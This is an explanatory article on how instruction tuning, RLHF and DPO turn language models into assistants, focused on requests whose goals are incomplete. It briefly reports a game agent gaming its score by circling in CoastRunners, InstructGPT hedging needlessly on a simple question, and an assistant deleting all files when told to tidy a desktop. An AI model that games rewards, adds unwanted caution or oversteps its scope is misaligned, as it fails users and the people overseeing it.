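# Instruction tuning and preference learning, and their limits when users' goals are incomplete

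## How a language model is turned into an assistant

Instruction tuning and preference learning are two ways of training a language model to do what people ask of it. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and without further training it continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good responses. Preference learning trains it on people's judgements about which of two or more responses is better. Developers usually apply both in sequence, and the best-known products are chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both methods were developed around requests whose purpose the user had already settled, such as translating a letter or summarising a report. They work less well when users have only partly worked out what they want.

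### Pretraining

Training starts with a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, depends on the probability that went to the token that really came next:

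loss = −log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and if it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

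A model has to learn a good deal about cooking and law to predict the next word of a recipe or a legal judgment well. But the training loss doesn't measure whether the model does what a person wants. A pretrained model treats a request as the start of a document, and the most likely continuation may not be an answer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories: about a child who lands in a tale of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This output is useless as an answer but reasonable as a continuation, because a line asking for a story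 plausibly comes from a list of writing exercises, and the next item on such a list is another exercise.

Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt in this example to illustrate the behaviour, but they did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting. Another of their prompts asks what a list in a piece of code is for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, though it does answer that question about half the time. So the pretrained model could often answer, but it did not reliably treat a request as something to carry out.

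### Fine-tuning, policy and reward

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen body of data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. The largest answered the same French request with a story about a lost and exhausted frog who jumps into a time machine. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes fine-tuning as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The amounts of computing used fit that description. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the final round of fine-tuning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day at a quadrillion operations a second.

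The effect was still large. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers (people paid to write or compare model responses) preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large.

Part of this fine-tuning used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the system receives after it acts. The rule by which it acts is its policy. For an assistant, the policy is the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible responses. In each round of training, the policy receives a request and generates a response, a scoring procedure assigns the response a reward, and an algorithm shifts the probabilities so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the set-up that Ouyang and colleagues used, the round ends there,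 without a further reply from the user.

The choice of reward matters because the reward is the only thing the training pushes towards. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent went round in circles, scored very well and never finished the race. The game had a score, but nobody has a formula for the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, so developers base the reward on people's judgements. Labellers compare responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they would choose. This prediction serves as the reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

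After pretraining, then, InstructGPT went through three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good responses to requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. Labellers ranked several responses to the same request, and the reward model learned from the rankings. This step used about 33,000 requests.
3. The policy trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model, on about 31,000 requests and with no further human labels.

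Developers can repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons. *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) still describes imitation followed by learning from preferences as the canonical order, but notes that many variants exist. The 2022 sequence should not be taken as the full recipe for a current model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rules for model behaviour, says that instruction-following, safety boundaries and personality often require different training techniques. The rules themselves do not include the training recipe.

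### Request, goal and interest

Suppose a user asks an assistant for "a personal essay about a hard lesson". Those words are the request. The goal is what the user wants the exchange to achieve, whether or not the request mentions it. Here, it might be an essay that wins a place on a writing course and sounds like the user. The user's interest is what would be good for them in the longer term, whether or not they want it today, which here might be learning to write such essays unaided. A draft could match the request perfectly but fall short of the goal and do nothing for the interest.

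Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divides the possible targets for an AI system more finely, into six. The system could do what the user instructs, but it may then take the instructions too literally, as in the story of King Midas. It could do what the user intends, but those intentions may rest on bad information or bad reasoning. It could do what the user's behaviour reveals they prefer, but Gabriel objects that people prefer things that harm them, and that people who have had little learn to want little. It could do what the user would want if they were rational and informed, but someone must then decide how to correct the user's actual preferences, and a rational, informed person can still want to do harm. It could do what is objectively best for the user, but this leaves open what the user owes to other people. Gabriel favours the sixth target, values, under which the system does what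 it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society.

Officially, developers have defined alignment with the user in terms of the user's goal. Ouyang and colleagues set out to make models act in accordance with the user's intention, including both explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as not being misled. In practice, they had to use contractors' preferences between responses as a stand-in for the user's goal. A team of about 40 contractors judged the responses without the users who had written the requests, inferring as best they could what each user wanted and skipping requests where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's interpretation could differ from what the user had in mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the field as a whole in similar terms, with alignment efforts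 relying heavily on preferences, which may themselves be underspecified, misinformed or harmful.

The essay request would have passed the contractors' filter without difficulty. There is nothing unclear about it, if one only has to read it.

In more recent statements, developers say they want models to do more than follow instructions literally. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company intends its Claude models to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and calls for care for people's "deep interests and intentions". OpenAI's rules direct models to follow the letter and spirit of instructions, and its principles for them include working to understand the user's goals and clarifying assumptions. These statements describe intended behavior, and both companies concede that their models do not always behave as described.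 OpenAI adds that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the response.

Some critics think that even the user's goal is too short-term a target. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on ratings and comparisons assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later. Their evidence includes a year-long study of cancer specialists, whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. The study is good evidence that what satisfies users can differ from what is in their interest. It is weaker evidence that training is the cause, since any tool that does part of a job might have the same effect, and Denton and colleagues do not claim that alignment methods are the only cause. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) usefully distinguishes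 two problems: satisfaction scores are a poor measure of users' interests, which is a failure of competence, and a developer may gain from keeping users engaged at the users' expense, which is a failure of loyalty. Better measurement would help with the first problem but might not affect the second.

Still, there is a decent case for judging an assistant by the user's goal and going no further. An assistant that answers a request for an essay with a writing lesson has replaced the user's view of their own good with someone else's. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and Jo and colleagues, who would like assistants to slow users down at times, admit that this raises a real tension with paternalism. Gabriel replies, in effect, that the disagreement is narrower than it looks, since most people accept health, security, education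 and social relationships as parts of a good life. That may be so, but it gives little guidance on whether to write the essay or teach the user to write it. The training methods are also presented as serving users' goals, so it is fairest to judge them by how well they do that.

Preventing harm to other people is a separate aim from following the user's instructions, and the two can conflict. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of equal size when instructed to be maximally biased. Judged only by how well it followed instructions, that was an improvement. Developers therefore treat the two aims separately. OpenAI lists preventing serious harm to users or others as its own goal, and Anthropic generally ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness when they conflict. Suppose the hard lesson in the user's essay concerns a brother's addiction, and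 the essay names him. The brother may have good reason to object, but his objection doesn't show that the assistant misunderstood the user. An essay can also harm nobody and still be wrong for the user.

### The first draft

The assistant answers the essay request at once. Its draft is a cleanly written first-person essay with a lesson that was hard to learn. It describes a failed exam, a conversation with a kind teacher and a summer of hard work, and closes with a paragraph on resilience. The user dislikes the draft but cannot say what to change when the assistant offers to revise it.

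A labeller who compared this draft with a clumsier one would very likely choose it, and it would count as a success in training. The user's reaction does not show what went wrong. They may have in mind a particular episode they did not mention, or a voice they would recognise if they heard it, or they may not yet have decided what the lesson was. Jo and colleagues use essay drafts to illustrate a further worry. A polished draft settles questions of structure, tone and content that the user had not yet asked, and it can then anchor the user to one version of the story. An agent, a system that acts as well as writes, might also have submitted the essay.

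Sometimes the user should have written a better request, but that requires a goal to describe, and people often begin a task with only part of one. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial, with details filled in as the need arises. On that view, the essay writer is an ordinary planner at an early stage, and even a perfect reader of intentions may find no complete intention. What happens when the goal that training should serve is incomplete at the time of the request?

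## Instruction tuning

Each training example in instruction tuning pairs a request with one response that somebody thought was good, but doesn't record what the requester was trying to achieve. If the requester's goal was incomplete, the writer of the response had to handle that somehow, and the model learns to handle it the same way.

### Pairs and their loss

Developers join the request and the response into one text, with markers between them. The model predicts tokens as it did in pretraining, but only its predictions within the response count towards the loss. If x is the request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response, then

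loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The request appears only to the right of the conditioning bars, as input to the model. Developers mask its tokens out of the sum because an assistant doesn't need to get better at writing users' requests. Many implementations average over tokens instead of summing.

Take a pair in which the request is to translate "The dog runs" into French and the response is "Le chien court". Suppose that each French word is one token and that a fourth token marks the end of the response. With invented probabilities, one update might change the loss like this:

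| Response token | Probability before | −log p | Probability after | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| chien | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| court | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Loss | | 2.41 | | 0.89 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that the model writes exactly this response, which rises from 9% to 41%.

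The loss compares the model with only one response. Any probability the model gives to another translation raises the loss, even if a French speaker would accept that translation. This does little harm in translation, where good answers resemble each other. But a request for a personal essay has thousands of good answers with almost nothing in common, and the right one depends on who is asking.

### FLAN

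The method's best-known early example is FLAN, a model that Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built at Google and described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, though Ouyang and colleagues list similar projects going back to 2019. The Google team started with a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, most of them built to test one skill, such as telling whether a film review is positive. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as an instruction. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

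Wei and colleagues wanted a model that could follow instructions for tasks it had not been trained on. They therefore sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and kept whole clusters out of training. To test whether FLAN could determine if one statement follows from another, they trained a version without any datasets of that type. They also left out paraphrasing datasets because the task was so similar.

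In "zero-shot" tests, FLAN received an instruction without worked examples. Using the template that had done best on separate development data, it beat the larger GPT-3, also tested zero-shot, on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when GPT-3 received a few worked examples. GPT-3 is a different model with different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with its own untuned version better isolates the effect of tuning. In that comparison, tuning helped on most datasets.

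Wei and colleagues then held out three task clusters and trained on one of the other seven, then on two, and so on. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. In another test, they removed the instructions and gave the model either bare inputs and outputs or the dataset's name in place of the instructions. Both versions did substantially worse, so training on many tasks does not by itself explain the gain.

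Instruction tuning improved models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks, but made models of 8 billion and fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the roughly forty training tasks may have filled the small models' capacity. Tuning probably does not harm all small models, since the smallest InstructGPT model did well, although that model had also been through preference learning.

Most of FLAN's training tasks had a reference answer, and the input for classification tasks ended with a list of the permitted answers. Whether a review is positive doesn't depend on who is asking, so a model trained on such tasks has little chance to learn that it might need to find out more about the user.

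### Demonstrations written by people

OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with tasks unlike FLAN's. By the labellers' count, classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had labellers write example responses (demonstrations) by hand. To compare the two kinds of training data, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million FLAN examples and another on about 13,000 demonstrations. Labellers preferred the FLAN copy's responses only about 30% of the time. These labellers came from the team that had written the demonstrations, which may have biased the result, but outside labellers ranked OpenAI's models similarly.

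Labellers wrote most of the requests in the training set as well as the demonstrations, because few people sent instructions to plain GPT-3. Of the 12,725 prompts, labellers wrote 11,295 and customers wrote 1,430. Some of the labellers' prompts were arbitrary tasks, and others imitated uses that people had described when they applied for access. Often a labeller wrote an instruction with several questions and answers, and OpenAI built multiple training examples from them. For nearly nine-tenths of the prompts, therefore, no user was waiting for the result, and the labeller who made up the request could also decide what would satisfy it.

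Labellers skipped the least clear prompts, but some unclear ones stayed in the data. They marked 5.1% of the demonstration prompts as ambiguous, though they did not annotate every prompt for ambiguity.

In the final evaluations, the labellers who judged trained models' responses had fuller guidance on unclear requests. Answering the question that users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" counted as helpful. If an instruction was too confusing to follow, asking for clarification and explaining what was confusing also counted as helpful. The people who wrote the demonstrations may not have had the same guidance, since it was written for evaluation and Ouyang and colleagues note that their instructions to labellers changed over the project.

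Their training runs also exposed a weakness in the loss, because a model could get worse at predicting the words a labeller would write while getting better at writing responses that labellers liked. They made sixteen passes through the demonstrations. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise, which normally means that a model is memorising its training data and that training should stop. Yet further passes improved both people's ratings and the reward model's scores, and they chose their final model by the reward model's score.

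### Ability or manner

Thirteen thousand examples are very few compared with the text used in pretraining, and *LIMA* (2023) proposes that a model learns very little from such examples. According to its hypothesis, now known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment (here, fine-tuning the model into an assistant) then teaches it the manner of an assistant, or "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

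If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs of requests and responses, some from question-and-answer forums and some they wrote themselves. They varied the requests, kept the responses uniform in style, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on the pairs. People judged the resulting model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert-annotated answer printed in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on a system that answers questions from the scientific literature. That is a strong result for so few examples, though people still preferred GPT-4's responses more than half the time.

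Some earlier findings also fit the hypothesis. FLAN outperformed its untuned version on only three of seven tests that involved finishing a sentence, which pretraining had already taught it to do. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages. Both were very rare in its fine-tuning data, so it must have learned about code elsewhere.

But the fact that a small set of examples is enough to train a good assistant doesn't show that fine-tuning can teach only style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on tests with right answers, in areas including mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Scores kept improving with more examples, following a power law. They also found that suitable fine-tuning made models much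 better at using new knowledge. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different measurements. *LIMA* measured which responses people preferred, while Raghavendra and colleagues used tests with right answers. A thousand examples could be plenty to make a model write like an assistant but far too few to make it as good at mathematics as it could become.

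*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate the two components directly. It objects that much of the support for the hypothesis is indirect, because people infer that alignment is shallow from the fact that shallow methods can produce an aligned model. The study extracts the superficial part of what a model learned in alignment, adds only that part to the pretrained model, and compares the result with the fully aligned model on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part did not account for everything the model learned in alignment.

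*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis's wording because nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". This let critics attack readings of the hypothesis that its supporters might not hold. The paper restates the hypothesis using algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. It then measures the complexity of three tasks (mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following) when the program can use a pretrained model. This approach seems more promising, since it measures how much has to be added to a pretrained model without having to settle whether the addition counts as knowledge.

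The dispute matters when users' goals are incomplete. Whether an assistant answers or asks a question seems to be a matter of style, which a modest number of examples might change. Noticing that a request lacks something important, and finding the question that would bring it out, seems more like an ability. If so, adding some questions to the training data might make a model ask more often without improving its questions.

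### What demonstrations teach about gaps

Suppose that 100 labellers receive a request that leaves out something important. Ninety-five of them fill the gap with a guess and answer, and five ask a question. If q is the probability that the model gives to answering, its average loss on this choice is

−0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q)

This sum is lowest when q is 0.95, so the model does best by copying the labellers' proportions. A program that samples from the model will ask a question in about one case in twenty, but a program that always takes the more likely option will never ask. The sum would be the same if all 100 users had wanted a question, because it does not include the users' wishes.

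The content of the guesses also affects what the model learns. A labeller asked for "a personal essay about a hard lesson" must recall or invent the lesson. If the labeller writes about a failed exam, the loss falls as the model assigns the failed exam more probability, even though the request doesn't mention one. Over many such pairs, the model learns to supply missing facts when it responds. A demonstration that began by asking which lesson the user had in mind would push the model toward asking instead.

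Requests like this can look clear. Ouyang and colleagues give sample prompts, fictional but modelled on real use, that include a request for ten science fiction books to read next and another for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The best books to suggest depend on what the user has already read, and the best ideas depend on the career. A labeller could write a decent list for either prompt without noticing that anything was missing, and so would have no reason to skip it.

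The labeller would often be right to go ahead with a guess. Someone who receives ten titles can cross out the three they know more quickly than they could describe their reading habits, and the list may remind them what they like. But a harmless guess and a very harmful one can look the same. The evaluation guidance gave an example of each. A model asked for a polite reply to an email should not invent the excuse that the user can't make it this time, but it can safely make up a context for an email to Socrates. The essay request could be either kind. An invented exam does no harm in a writing exercise, but in an application to a writing course it would be a lie about the applicant's life. Both requests would be worded the same, and the labeller has no way to find out which one the user means.

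This argument is inferred from how the training works. Ouyang and colleagues report the share of ambiguous prompts in their data but not the share of demonstrations that ask a question, so the figure of five in a hundred is only an illustration. Skipping very unclear prompts left InstructGPT without examples of how to respond to them. This did not teach it to guess, but its behaviour in those cases had to carry over from requests that people could answer.

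### Written rules for unclear requests

Laboratories now also state in writing what they want their models to do when a request is unclear. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, had "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its defaults, as listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The addition lets the model state its assumptions and proceed, rather than guess silently or hold up the user with a question.

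OpenAI made the guidance stricter when it released agents. According to its *Model Release Notes*, since September 2025 an agent may act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The scope covers subgoals and costs as well as actions. The version that OpenAI (2025) published that October gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate.

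*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Under one of them, faithfulness to human intent, OpenAI warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) replaces the user's judgement with its own. GPT, the document's new name for the model, should cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

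OpenAI's examples help show when GPT should check with the user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when a user compares job offers, GPT may rely on a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and easy to correct. When a user orders chicken pad thai and an old email mentions a severe peanut allergy, GPT should raise the allergy before placing the order. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them from buying sweets on impulse. If the user then asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check once and order it if they confirm, but if they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without checking. So GPT should ask when a wrong guess could do harm or would conflict with an earlier instruction,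 and otherwise it should generally proceed with the task.

Mowshowitz likes much of the new version, but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. He finds the pad thai example odd, since the dish normally comes with crushed peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. The examples are also limited because the user with the allergy and the user who wants cake could answer GPT's question at once, while the essay writer who has not yet decided what the lesson was could not. The document touches on people who have more thinking to do, such as someone about to send an angry email. GPT can help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

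Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's principles both discourage literal obedience, but they differ in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. When a request is unclear, outsiders can more easily test a rule about when to check with the user, but a model with good judgement might do better in cases that no rule covers.

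Either kind of document changes a model only when developers train on it or place it in the model's input. In instruction tuning, developers would write some demonstrations in which the assistant states an assumption or asks a question, and others in which it rightly does neither. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it said it was exploring new training methods to help its models internalise the principles.

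## Preference learning

Choosing the better of several responses is often much easier than writing a good one, and preference learning relies on this.

### Why collect comparisons

People can often recognise a result that they could not produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed their method partly for tasks where "we can only recognize the desired behavior". One of their simulated robots, Hopper, has a single leg. It is hard to show Hopper how to do a backflip or to write a formula that rewards one, so the researchers watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one they preferred. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do another.

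They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare consistently. In tests with simulated feedback, comparisons also worked much better than scores for training the robots, though neither was consistently better in Atari games.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgements of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. They also point out that imitation can reproduce common mistakes. If half of all people believe a misconception, a language model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A comparison can mark the true answer as better, however common the false one is.

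This is an advantage when a user's goal is tacit, meaning that the user would recognise the right result but cannot describe it. Suppose the person who asked for an essay about a hard lesson sees two drafts, one polished and one plain. They may know at once that the plain one sounds more like them, even if they could never have written usable instructions for that style. An assistant could learn more from a few such choices than from a longer request.

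Choosing between drafts shows what a user wants only if one of the drafts comes close to it and the user does the choosing. In training, a labeller usually chooses instead, so the model learns the labeller's sense of good writing. That is still very useful, because labellers, like users, can't fully describe what makes an essay good.

### From choices to scores

To collect a pair, developers take a request x, sample two responses from the instruction-tuned model and show them to a labeller. They record the preferred response as y_w (the winner) and the other as y_l (the loser). Labellers sometimes can't choose, so Christiano and colleagues let them mark two video clips as equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or as impossible to compare, which excluded the pair from the data.

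Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, not a list of choices. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

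Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

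Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

The Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistent choices as noise that fades as the difference in scores grows. But Christiano and colleagues thought people make mistakes even on easy pairs, so they assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of either choice below 95% however large the difference. In the 2025 talk *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin argues that labellers often disagree because they hold different views, which a single score for each response cannot represent.

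The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers train it on the labellers' choices with this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss has the same form as the pretraining loss, but the reward model predicts the labeller's choice instead of the next token. If the reward model scores the winner 2 and the loser 1, the loss is 0.31, and if the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. The trained reward model can then score responses that no labeller has seen.

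### Training the policy on the scores

In the next step, the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. The standard RLHF objective is to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over requests and over the policy's own responses:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model that this stage starts from. The second term penalises the policy for differing from the reference model. If both give a response the same probability, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. If the policy makes the response ten times as likely as the reference model does, the penalty is 2.3β, so β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

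Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse into giving a single high-scoring response.

The objective has an exact solution. For one request, define a policy

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

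r(y) = β log(π_best(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference model cancels out, leaving

average reward minus penalty = β log Z − β × KL(π, π_best)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π_best. This policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r / β) and rescales them.

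This shows how preference learning can depart from the demonstrations. Take the earlier illustration, in which a model that imitated its labellers asked a question 5% of the time when a request left out something important. Now suppose that the reward model gives all the answers one score and all the questions another, one point apart. The best policy would then ask this often:

| β | If questions score one point higher | If answers score one point higher |
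|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | less than 0.001% |

A fairly small preference among labellers can make a rare behaviour the usual one, or nearly eliminate it. Whether preference learning makes a model ask more questions depends on which responses the labellers prefer.

In practice, developers can't calculate π_best directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. They approximate it with reinforcement learning, often using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

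### InstructGPT's comparison stage

InstructGPT is now a historical example, but Ouyang and colleagues documented its comparison stage well. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each request. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons. However, pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a ranking in the same step.

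The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

Most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit costs. Where several labellers judged the same responses, those who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers also divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models, each on data from four of the groups. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups with 72% accuracy, and the choices of labellers in the remaining group with 70% accuracy. They therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

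In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A comparison with the model trained only on demonstrations is a better test of preference learning, and labellers preferred InstructGPT in about 73% of those cases. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

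Training on the reward model also made the policy worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in further training on pretraining text. Raising β worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two reading-comprehension tests.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed some of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told labellers to reward epistemic humility. If so, the reward model had learned that labellers liked caution but had not learned when caution was inappropriate.

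### Direct preference optimization

RLHF involves training several models and generating many responses along the way, and it can be unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = β log(π_best(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

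We can also use this formula to find, for any policy, a reward that makes it the best policy. So we can put the policy we are training in place of π_best and choose the policy whose implied reward best predicts the labellers' choices, without first learning a separate reward.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses. Both are responses to the same request, so they share the same Z, and it disappears when we subtract:

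P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both log ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose an update doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. If β is 0.5, the predicted probability rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. If β is 0.1, the same update raises the predicted probability only to 53%, so the policy has to move much further to fit the same choice.

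Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, it can fall even if the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. Instruction tuning, by contrast, trains the model directly to produce the good response.

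In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These results come from models with at most 6 billion parameters and are stronger evidence that DPO was competitive with PPO than that it was better. DPO is also much simpler to use. In theory, both methods optimise the same objective, so DPO relies on the same assumptions about users as RLHF.

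### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and methods in unusual detail. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages of training after pretraining: instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues kept this order for the institute's next models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The new models include a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

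For Think, the researchers collected 200,000 requests and had two Qwen3 models respond to each. They always treated the 32-billion-parameter model's response as the winner and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's as the loser, without having a person or an AI system compare the two. They relied on the larger model being better overall, following an idea called delta learning, which holds that the contrast between two responses matters more than the quality of either one.

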